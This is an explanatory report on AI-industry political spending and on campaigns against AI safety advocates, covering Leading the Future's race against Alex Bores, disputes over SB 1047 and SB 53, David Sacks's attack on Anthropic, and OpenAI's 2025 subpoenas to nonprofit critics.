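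Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, took its model from Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a major donor to both super PACs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. They gave as individuals, so the super PAC is not OpenAI's, but a legislator who opposed it could expect to antagonize one of the company's most senior executives.

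### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that December. In *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, he wrote that the committee first pledged to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised the figure to at least $10 million. He said its founders wanted to "make an example" of him and warned that a win for them would have a chilling effect on every statehouse.

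The committee's stated objection was that Congress should take the lead on AI regulation, which it said it supported (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). A Manhattan Democrat could easily disagree with that, and the committee's advertisements focused instead on attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration enforcement, and for taking donations from its employees.

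Bores had worked at Palantir, and he says he quit over that work. Some of the advertisements went further and accused him of building and selling technology used for deportations. His campaign sent one of the committee's affiliates a letter that called the claims false and defamatory and demanded that it stop, according to News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among the committee's donors, and it seems unlikely that he objected to Bores for having worked there.

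The attack brought Bores powerful friends. Transformer's figures for the main outside spenders show that his side had far more money than Leading the Future:

| Spender | Aim | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the pro-regulation Public First network | Elect Bores | $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
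| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | Elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Anthropic helped fund a nonprofit in the Public First network on the condition that the company's donations not be spent on elections. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

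On 23 June 2026 Lasher, another state legislator, won the Democratic primary with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Lasher had been the favourite from the start. He was a protégé of the retiring congressman, and both the congressman and the governor endorsed him. Independent polls showed Bores nine points behind in April and within four points, or ahead, in May. The betting market Kalshi put Bores's chances at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% on the day before the vote. Both trends suggest that the attacks did not ruin his campaign, though they don't prove that the attacks helped him, since his own side was spending heavily by then.

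The victory also did little for the committee's policy goals. In his speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either, and he pledged to pursue much the same regulation as Bores (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was signalling that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was signalling that it would support anyone who led one.

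The threat did not deter some politicians. In November 2026 Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the sponsors of two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But both had committed to the issue before Bores lost. If the threat worked, it persuaded other legislators not to sponsor bills, and there is no way to know how many.

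### The case for outspending an opponent

Defenders of these campaigns have the law on their side. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, it struck down a ban on corporate spending on ballot questions, and *Citizens United* (2010) extended the protection to independent corporate spending on candidates. These rulings rest on the view that voters can judge arguments for themselves. An advertisement can't force anyone to vote a certain way, and a state that capped spending would have to decide when a speaker had said enough. Airbnb's hosts, Uber's drivers and the companies whose business the measures would have changed all had interests at stake.

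Bores's race supports part of this argument. His allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and he still lost, so spending more doesn't guarantee a win. A politician who proposes to regulate an industry should also expect it to oppose his election, and companies can legitimately use a campaign to tell voters why he shouldn't have power over them.

The defence is weaker for what the money paid for. A right to spend without limit doesn't make an advertisement accurate or excuse a campaign that presents a paid consultant as an independent civil-rights leader. It also doesn't justify the treatment of Dubal, who wasn't running for office and whose only power over Uber came from her arguments.

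Some critics also cannot legally respond to large spending on candidates with spending of their own. A 501(c)(3) charity could campaign against Proposition 22, within its lobbying limit, but it could not spend money to help elect Bores, even though Leading the Future targeted him for sponsoring the kind of law such charities promote.

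## 2023–2025: how executives and investors described AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates need legislators and reporters to believe that they are honest and know their subject. From 2023, their opponents attacked that credibility by calling them irrational, bought, or useful to the companies they wanted to regulate. The best-known attacks came more from investors and a White House official than from the frontier companies.

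### Andreessen and the "doomers"

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. By September 2023 it was familiar enough for Politico to use "Silicon Valley doomers" in a headline about British AI policy. The word describes a temperament, so a speaker can use it to dismiss an argument without saying what is wrong with it.

On 16 October 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the firm's website. In a section headed "The Enemy", he first writes that the enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people". He then describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that he says has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He traces many of its ideas to Communism and writes that the people who hold them are "captured"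 and suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage.

If Andreessen thinks someone worries about AI because she is resentful, he has no need to look at her reasons, and she can't answer his diagnosis with better evidence.

He also made a serious argument that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down would lead to deaths that he called "a form of murder". Regulators do get more blame for harms they allow than for benefits they delay. But someone who thinks AI could kill millions could use the same reasoning to accuse him of murder. The argument supports faster development only if it would save more lives than it endangers, and he and the advocates disagree about whether it would.

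Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case if he had stopped before the manifesto's list of enemies. According to Wikipedia's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that year, published counterarguments, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

Andreessen spoke as an investor. By the following summer, his firm, a16z, held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, according to a letter from the firm (2024), and it later helped fund Leading the Future. He also treated "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as names for one campaign, although some researchers studying AI's present harms were at the time accusing those studying extinction risk of helping the AI companies.

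### Who paid for the fellows in Congress

That accusation had appeared in Politico three days before the manifesto. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was close to effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with given resources, and had long worried that AI could threaten human survival.

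The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity, and a fellow in a fourth senator's office had come directly from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic.

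The critics Bordelon quoted did not speak for developers or investors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported a licensing system for advanced AI, which Raji thought would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the extinction warnings close to "fearmongering".

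The objection about disclosure was harder to answer. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. A senator's aide helps decide which problems a bill addresses, and colleagues can't account for a funder's opinions if they don't know who the funder is.

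Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that neither it nor its funders were seeking money. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. But Bordelon found a 2022 document that invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said they did not need to share any worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

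Outside funding of this kind was legal and common. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in government, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds fellows in Congress.

Bordelon showed that a foundation with firm views on AI was paying people who worked on AI bills, but not that these fellows worked for the companies' benefit. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told him that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", but a foundation paid their salaries. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners".

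The story became cruder as others retold it. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Bordelon had found some of the fellows' placements on Horizon's public website. The Washington Examiner later repeated the charge in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, citing the same seed money. OpenAI later suspected a different billionaire, Musk, of backing its critics, and in 2026 a much larger campaign targeted EA's funding.

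### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was accused of having a financial interest of his own. He testified for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, had introduced the bill, and three advocacy groups co-sponsored it, including Encode and the center's lobbying arm. Hendrycks was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and launched publicly on 16 July, while the bill was before the legislature.

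Within days Gorrell, in an article for the technology site Pirate Wires (2024), argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his own bill would create. Hendrycks answered that the bill called for audits of whether a company had done what it claimed, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Gorrell replied, reasonably, that such an auditor would need test data, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. The article had less support for its claim that the center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, who then worked there and later received OpenAI's subpoena at Encode, had said that his group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

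On 25 July, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company added that it held no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements (Gray Swan, 2024).

The blog Astral Codex Ten valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for inventing a conflict of interest. If the figure is roughly right, giving up the equity is strong evidence that he did not support the bill for the money. But the critics had described a real conflict, whatever their motives, and he could have dealt with it before the company launched.

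The same charge would have done little damage to a16z, which had far more money at stake in AI regulation and mentioned its AI investments at the start of its letter against the bill. Legislators expect investors to defend their investments, but they listen to someone like Hendrycks partly because they think he has nothing to gain, so even a possible gain greatly damages his credibility.

### Would SB 1047 have sent developers to jail?

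Opponents of SB 1047 said that its supporters would put programmers in prison. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, organised a letter against the bill, and more than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The claim had a basis in the bill. Until August 2024, SB 1047 required developers to certify their compliance to a new state agency "under penalty of perjury". According to the official summary of one version, reproduced by Plural Policy, this expanded the scope of a crime. But perjury in California means knowingly stating something false as true. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a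 model are not perjury, and called the letter's claim a "scare tactic".

| Statement or text | Who could go to jail |
| --- | --- |
| Y Combinator's letter | A developer who failed to anticipate misuse |
| a16z's published interview on the bill | A developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the agency |
| The bill before the August amendments | A developer who knowingly certified something false |
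| The bill as the legislature passed it | Nobody under the perjury clause, which was gone |

Y Combinator's version was false, while a16z's was close to the bill's text. In its August letter, a16z also made the best case against the perjury clause. Under the bill, company officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might reasonably cause. Nobody can know these precisely, so officers would fear prosecution if they left out a remote danger, and their lawyers would tell them to list everything. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. Its argument was a good reason to remove the clause, but it did not support the claim that someone could be jailed for honestly failing to foresee a harm.

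Legislators replaced the bill's criminal penalties with civil ones in amendments on 15 August, according to Tech Policy Press. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) requires only a statement of compliance to the attorney general. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that lawmakers had changed the bill partly to accommodate opposition caused by misreadings of it. This suggests that false claims about a bill can affect the law. It is less clear whether labels such as "doomer" change anyone's opinion, and no poll or experiment seems to have tested this.

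Supporters of the bill used harsh language too. One of them, Lovely, accused a16z in *Lies and deception* of having "lied" to avoid regulation. A lie requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, and a16z had published legal arguments for its reading of the bill. Some were poor. Brookings found that the firm had misread the definition of a developer when it claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) regardless of cost. But a16z may have believed its arguments, so "misleading" would have been easier to defend. a16z objected to Wiener's "characterization of us as fearmongers". The next year a White House official accused Anthropic of fearmongering.

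### Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture

On 13 October 2025 Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature". According to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, he also wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where the technology was heading. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

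David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means a regulated company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks was also a venture capitalist and shared a16z's concern for startups, but he spoke as a government official who could influence federal policy toward Anthropic.

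Clark called the attack "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some, according to The Decoder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then rejected Sacks's claims in a statement and stressed how much the company agreed with Vice President JD Vance. Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

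Sacks's theory is economically plausible. Rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and a16z had told Wiener that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay for outside counsel. Raji had made a similar argument about licensing in 2023, although she wanted more regulation of today's AI and Sacks wanted less. A company in Anthropic's position could sincerely fear AI and still gain from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

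The details of the bills fit the theory badly. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such rules cover Anthropic but not most startups. a16z argued in 2024 that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but a startup that can spend that much on training one model can probably afford legal counsel.

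Anthropic's lobbying also doesn't fit the claim that it was trying to burden its rivals. It asked California to weaken SB 1047, and the legislature agreed to let the attorney general sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Brookings thought this change significantly reduced the bill's protection. Anthropic did shape a bill that would bind it, which is part of what regulatory capture means, but the change made the bill lighter for its competitors too.

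Sacks was least convincing about who was responsible for the state bills. Wiener had published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and asked for comments, and its co-sponsors were nonprofits. He had also asked Y Combinator for its views that year.

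## 2025: OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics

On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode posted a thread on X about the subpoenas he had received from OpenAI in August. He said he had waited until Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September so the story would not distract from the bill. He accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind all of them.

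Jason Kwon of OpenAI answered the same day and published the list of documents OpenAI had demanded. This let readers compare OpenAI's stated purpose with its requests, which outsiders can rarely do in such disputes.

### Musk's lawsuit and the campaigns against the restructuring

Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding aims as a nonprofit. He filed a new suit in federal court in Northern California that August, according to Fortune (2025), and later asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to stop the restructuring. Encode's amicus brief concerned that request. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and now campaigned against its restructuring, said the brief addressed one legal question, whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. In comments collected in *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, Page noted that Delaware's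 attorney general had also filed an amicus brief in the case.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request in March 2025. By then, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The judge wrote that this bid undermined his claim that the restructuring would do him irreparable harm, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer, which the company called a "sham bid" meant to impede its fundraising.

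In April OpenAI countersued, claiming that Musk had tried to damage the company through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and the bid. On 12 August the judge ruled that these counterclaims could go ahead, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for people who might have helped Musk.

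Several nonprofits were meanwhile running their own campaigns against the restructuring. In the summer of 2025, The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a research nonprofit into a commercial company. The Midas Project and Encode also worked on an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, that asked OpenAI to be transparent about the terms of the restructuring. Encode had joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) in a separate letter, "Not For Private Gain". Ekō had its own campaign page.

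### From August to October

The deputy came to Calvin's home in early August, as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Kwon later said that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin remembers being so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Their accounts conflict, but the deputy's involvement matters little, because the subpoena's demands would have been the same if a courier had delivered it.

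OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, who was the only employee of The Midas Project. Field (2025), in the Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that a man from a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations came to Johnston's home in Oklahoma with legal documents on the evening of 19 August. Johnston was travelling in California, and his roommate texted him about the visit. He eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for The Midas Project.

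The San Francisco Standard first reported in September that OpenAI had asked Encode about any part Musk played in founding it and any contact with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. According to Futurism's summary, at least two other AI safety nonprofits, which the Standard did not name, had received similar demands. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* portrayed OpenAI as suspecting Musk and Zuckerberg of conspiring against it. In an October thread, Calvin drew attention to another of OpenAI's demands, for all his communications about SB 53.

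Johnston then described his own subpoena, and other groups disclosed theirs. By 20 October the known recipients were Encode, The Midas Project, LASST, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which matches NBC's count of at least seven. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, had received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received its own on 2 October.

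### The nine requests

Kwon's published list contains nine requests. They repeatedly refer to "You or ENCODE", which suggests that they come from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally. Here they are by subject, with OpenAI's numbering.

| Subject | No. | Documents OpenAI demanded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk and Meta | 1 | Any part that Musk or his associates played in forming Encode |
| | 2 | Any coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute on work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit |
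| | 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit |
| | 4 | Any gift, grant, loan or investment from Musk, made or merely considered |
| | 8 | Any part Musk played in the open letter |
| | 9 | Musk's February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI |
| All funders | 5 | Every funder of Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution |
| OpenAI's governance | 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it |
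| SB 53 | 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any part Musk played |

Most of the list concerns Musk, as Kwon said. A company worried about secret money from Musk would naturally ask Request 4, and even thezvi, who attacked the subpoenas at length, did not fault OpenAI for asking it.

Request 5 is different because it covers every donor, including those with no connection to Musk. OpenAI asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funding, so a simple list might have been enough, but Encode would still have had to give up the confidentiality that the law normally allows its donors.

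Request 6 does not mention Musk. For a group campaigning against the restructuring, it covered nearly every email, draft and meeting note from the campaign. Johnston received a similar request and said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some news reports described this as a demand for his communications with journalists and lawmakers, but by his account the request covered those people because he had talked to them about OpenAI's structure. The practical result was the same, and it was serious for *The OpenAI Files*, which drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees.

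Request 7 attracted the most criticism. It names Musk only as an example, after the word "including", so it is not limited to him. Request 2 already covered any coordination with Musk on Encode's lobbying about OpenAI, so request 7 mainly added Encode's correspondence about SB 53 with everybody else. Calvin said this meant private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 was partly a bill to protect whistleblowers, and OpenAI, one of the companies it would bind, was asking to see who had talked to the bill's advocates.

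OpenAI also asked LASST for all its documents about two other bills: SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, so that request was at least loosely connected to him. The subpoena to Johnston did not mention any bill.

### Kwon's defence

Kwon argued that Musk was suing OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that OpenAI was entitled to find out who was helping him. Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and it had not fully disclosed its funders. Kwon thought it odd that an AI safety organisation would side with Musk, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He argued that a subpoena is a normal consequence of getting involved in a lawsuit, that it is not an accusation and carries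 no penalty, and that a recipient with no relevant documents can say so.

He also defended the wording. Lawyers normally ask for "all" documents on a subject, and the other side's lawyers object, refuse some requests and negotiate the rest down. Lawyers have good reason to start broad. If OpenAI had asked only about payments from Musk, a group that received his money through an intermediary could have truthfully answered that it had received none. A lawyer who starts with a narrow request may also run out of time to send a broader one. On this view, critics were treating an opening position as OpenAI's real demand.

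Kwon's case is strongest on Encode's connection to the lawsuit. Encode chose to file a brief in a dispute between two very rich opponents, and it could hardly expect OpenAI to ignore that. Page replied that OpenAI could find funding information in the brief itself. But such disclosures usually cover who paid for the brief, while Kwon was asking about the organization's funding as a whole.

The same reasoning does not cover LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō, which, according to Page, had filed no brief in the case. Like Encode, they had publicly criticised the restructuring. In a second post, Kwon said that after Musk sued, several organisations had run campaigns "backing" his opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about their funding and any coordination. If that justifies a subpoena, anyone who agrees with Musk about OpenAI could receive one, whatever their reasons.

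His claim about negotiation also assumes that the two sides negotiated. Encode sent a formal objection, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon said that the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly, that Encode's lawyer had denied having some of the documents and refused to produce others, and that discovery had closed. Both descriptions could be accurate if the civil exchanges came before the objection. But neither man described OpenAI offering to drop request 7 or limit it to Musk. The Future of Life Institute's subpoena came only eight days before Kwon said discovery had closed, which left little time to narrow anything.

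Encode also could not answer the whole list by saying it had no relevant documents. It could say so about Musk's money, but not truthfully about SB 53, which it had spent months working on.

### What grounds did OpenAI have for suspicion?

OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was organising others against it. It said in a court statement on 21 August that he had approached Zuckerberg about joining the bid, and documents unsealed the following March confirmed this. Musk had texted Zuckerberg on 3 February 2025 to ask whether he was open to bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property with Musk and others (Rogelberg, 2026, *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*). Zuckerberg offered to talk about it, but neither he nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made a bid. The approach explains why OpenAI's lawyers included Meta in the subpoenas, which had puzzled some critics.

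Musk's money could also have reached Encode through the Future of Life Institute, which had funded Encode and had received $10 million from Musk in 2015 for research on AI safety. OpenAI named the institute beside Musk and Meta in requests 2 and 3, so its lawyers had evidently noticed the link. It was reasonable to ask about it, but the gift was ten years old and public, and Musk made it in the year he helped found OpenAI. To show that he was paying for Encode's work in 2025, OpenAI would have needed evidence of newer money or of some instruction attached to it. Facebook's research on Soros had the same gap between funding an organisation and directing its campaign.

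The groups also had obvious reasons of their own to criticise OpenAI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said that most people in AI safety were sceptical of its restructuring. Page said that Encode and the three groups that had filed no brief had all criticised Musk in public. Johnston said OpenAI could have looked up The Midas Project's tax return and seen that it took in less than $75,000 the year before, which he suggested made Musk an unlikely funder.

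The subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation is the hardest to explain. The foundation's staff had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the restructuring, and Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, says they told OpenAI then that they had no financial or other relationship with Musk. OpenAI may not have believed them, but its subpoena also asked for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance, in addition to asking about the foundation's ties to Musk and Zuckerberg. Bell thought the company wanted to learn what the foundation was planning.

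Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, gave the San Francisco Standard an explanation that went beyond Musk. She said the main goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether those funders held equity in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That would explain request 5, because a list of all donors would include any who had invested in a rival company. But her explanation also makes the request harder to defend as part of the Musk case. A donor with shares in Anthropic might have a conflict of interest that the public should know about, but identifying that donor would not show whether Musk had harassed OpenAI.

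### The complaints against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI also filed complaints against some of the groups. CANI, which opposed OpenAI's move toward a for-profit business, faced both a complaint and a subpoena. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the group.

One reported piece of evidence for that suspicion was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI took the name as a sign of a connection to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The elderly couple who owned the company told the San Francisco Standard that they had named it after the street, formerly Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it.

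The mistake does not prove that CANI had no hidden backer, and O'Leary was right that some of the groups had not publicly disclosed their funders. But a phone call to the owners could have settled the question about the house. OpenAI treated a coincidence of names as evidence, which suggests that its lawyers had already decided what they expected to find.

### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Kwon said the subpoenas were not about SB 53, because OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. Calvin said he laughed out loud when he read that, and Goldman reported that Lehane's post was one reason Calvin decided to speak out.

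OpenAI's letter to Newsom's office is the best test of these claims. In it, OpenAI proposed that a federal agreement or the European code should count as compliance. A former AI policy researcher shared the letter on X in early September, while the bill was still being negotiated.

There was a respectable argument for the proposal. A company that has to prove the same thing to three governments in three formats spends time on paperwork that it might otherwise spend on safety. The European code contains real safety commitments, and lawmakers often accept compliance with one set of rules as compliance with another.

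But in the same post, Kwon wrote that OpenAI was one of the first companies to sign the European code and one of the few that tested its models with the American and British government institutes. OpenAI had therefore already done the kinds of things it wanted California to accept in place of the state's own rules. Depending on the exact terms, the company might have counted as compliant on the day the law took effect without doing anything new.

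That would have mattered because SB 53 requires some developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report when they release a model, to report critical safety incidents to the state, and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk. An agreement to let a federal agency test a model does not by itself give the public or California any of this information. Calvin said the proposal would waive every requirement for any company that did any evaluation work with the federal government. He opposed the proposal, and his summary left out the European option, but it was a reasonable reading of the letter.

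Kwon's statement may be accurate in a narrow sense, since OpenAI could have avoided formally opposing the bill while asking for an amendment that would have removed most of its effect on the company. But the statement is misleading about what OpenAI wanted from Newsom. Anthropic, by comparison, had endorsed the bill.

Lehane's claim has slightly more support. The law as signed lets California accept a federal standard for reporting critical incidents instead of its own, if the federal standard is at least about as strict. That is a step toward harmonisation, though far smaller than the exemption OpenAI had requested.

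The letter also changes the significance of request 7. In August and September, OpenAI and Encode were on opposite sides of a negotiation over how much of SB 53 would apply to OpenAI. If Encode had complied with the request, OpenAI would have received Encode's correspondence with the legislators who were deciding the matter. No document shows that OpenAI's lawyers wanted the correspondence to use in the negotiation. But the company did have a use for it outside the Musk lawsuit, and Kwon's assurance that OpenAI did not oppose the bill obscured this.

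### What the subpoenas cost the groups

None of the groups is known to have handed over everything OpenAI requested. Encode told OpenAI that it would produce no documents and that Musk did not fund it. Johnston found a lawyer, discussed the requests with other recipients, and learned that lawyers considered them unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. Whether a judge would have enforced the requests depends on discovery and First Amendment law, and OpenAI does not appear to have asked one to do so against Encode.

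James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that to answer the subpoenas the groups would have to search their records extensively and run up large legal fees, and that asking a court to cancel them would cost just as much. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Grimmelmann thought broad requests might be appropriate between giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He suggested OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. He also compared the subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that criticised X.

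After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal claims, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. He called this "another way of constraining speech". OpenAI did not make the insurers' decisions and may never have thought about his insurance. But a watchdog that cannot get insurance has to be more careful about what it publishes, because a single lawsuit could force it to close.

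The subpoenas seem not to have silenced their recipients. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life but still described it to a large audience. Johnston said the subpoena had not worked on him but might have worked on someone less experienced or more easily intimidated. Any effect on people who had not yet criticised OpenAI would be invisible. For example, a former employee who read that the company had demanded Johnston's files might reasonably decide not to talk to him.

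Bell said the attention to the subpoenas was a distraction from the restructuring itself, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide on. Johnston wondered whether OpenAI had meant to overwhelm its critics with paperwork during those weeks. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with the schedule of the Musk lawsuit, in which the judge had just let the counterclaims proceed and discovery was about to close.

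### What the magistrate judge objected to

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence for the trial judge, had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. He was referring to August 2025, when OpenAI was seeking documents from Meta about Musk's bid. Meta said OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI. According to NDTV, Musk's lawyers said he had already handed over documents about the bid and called OpenAI's discovery "expansive", while OpenAI's lawyers denied that it was expansive.

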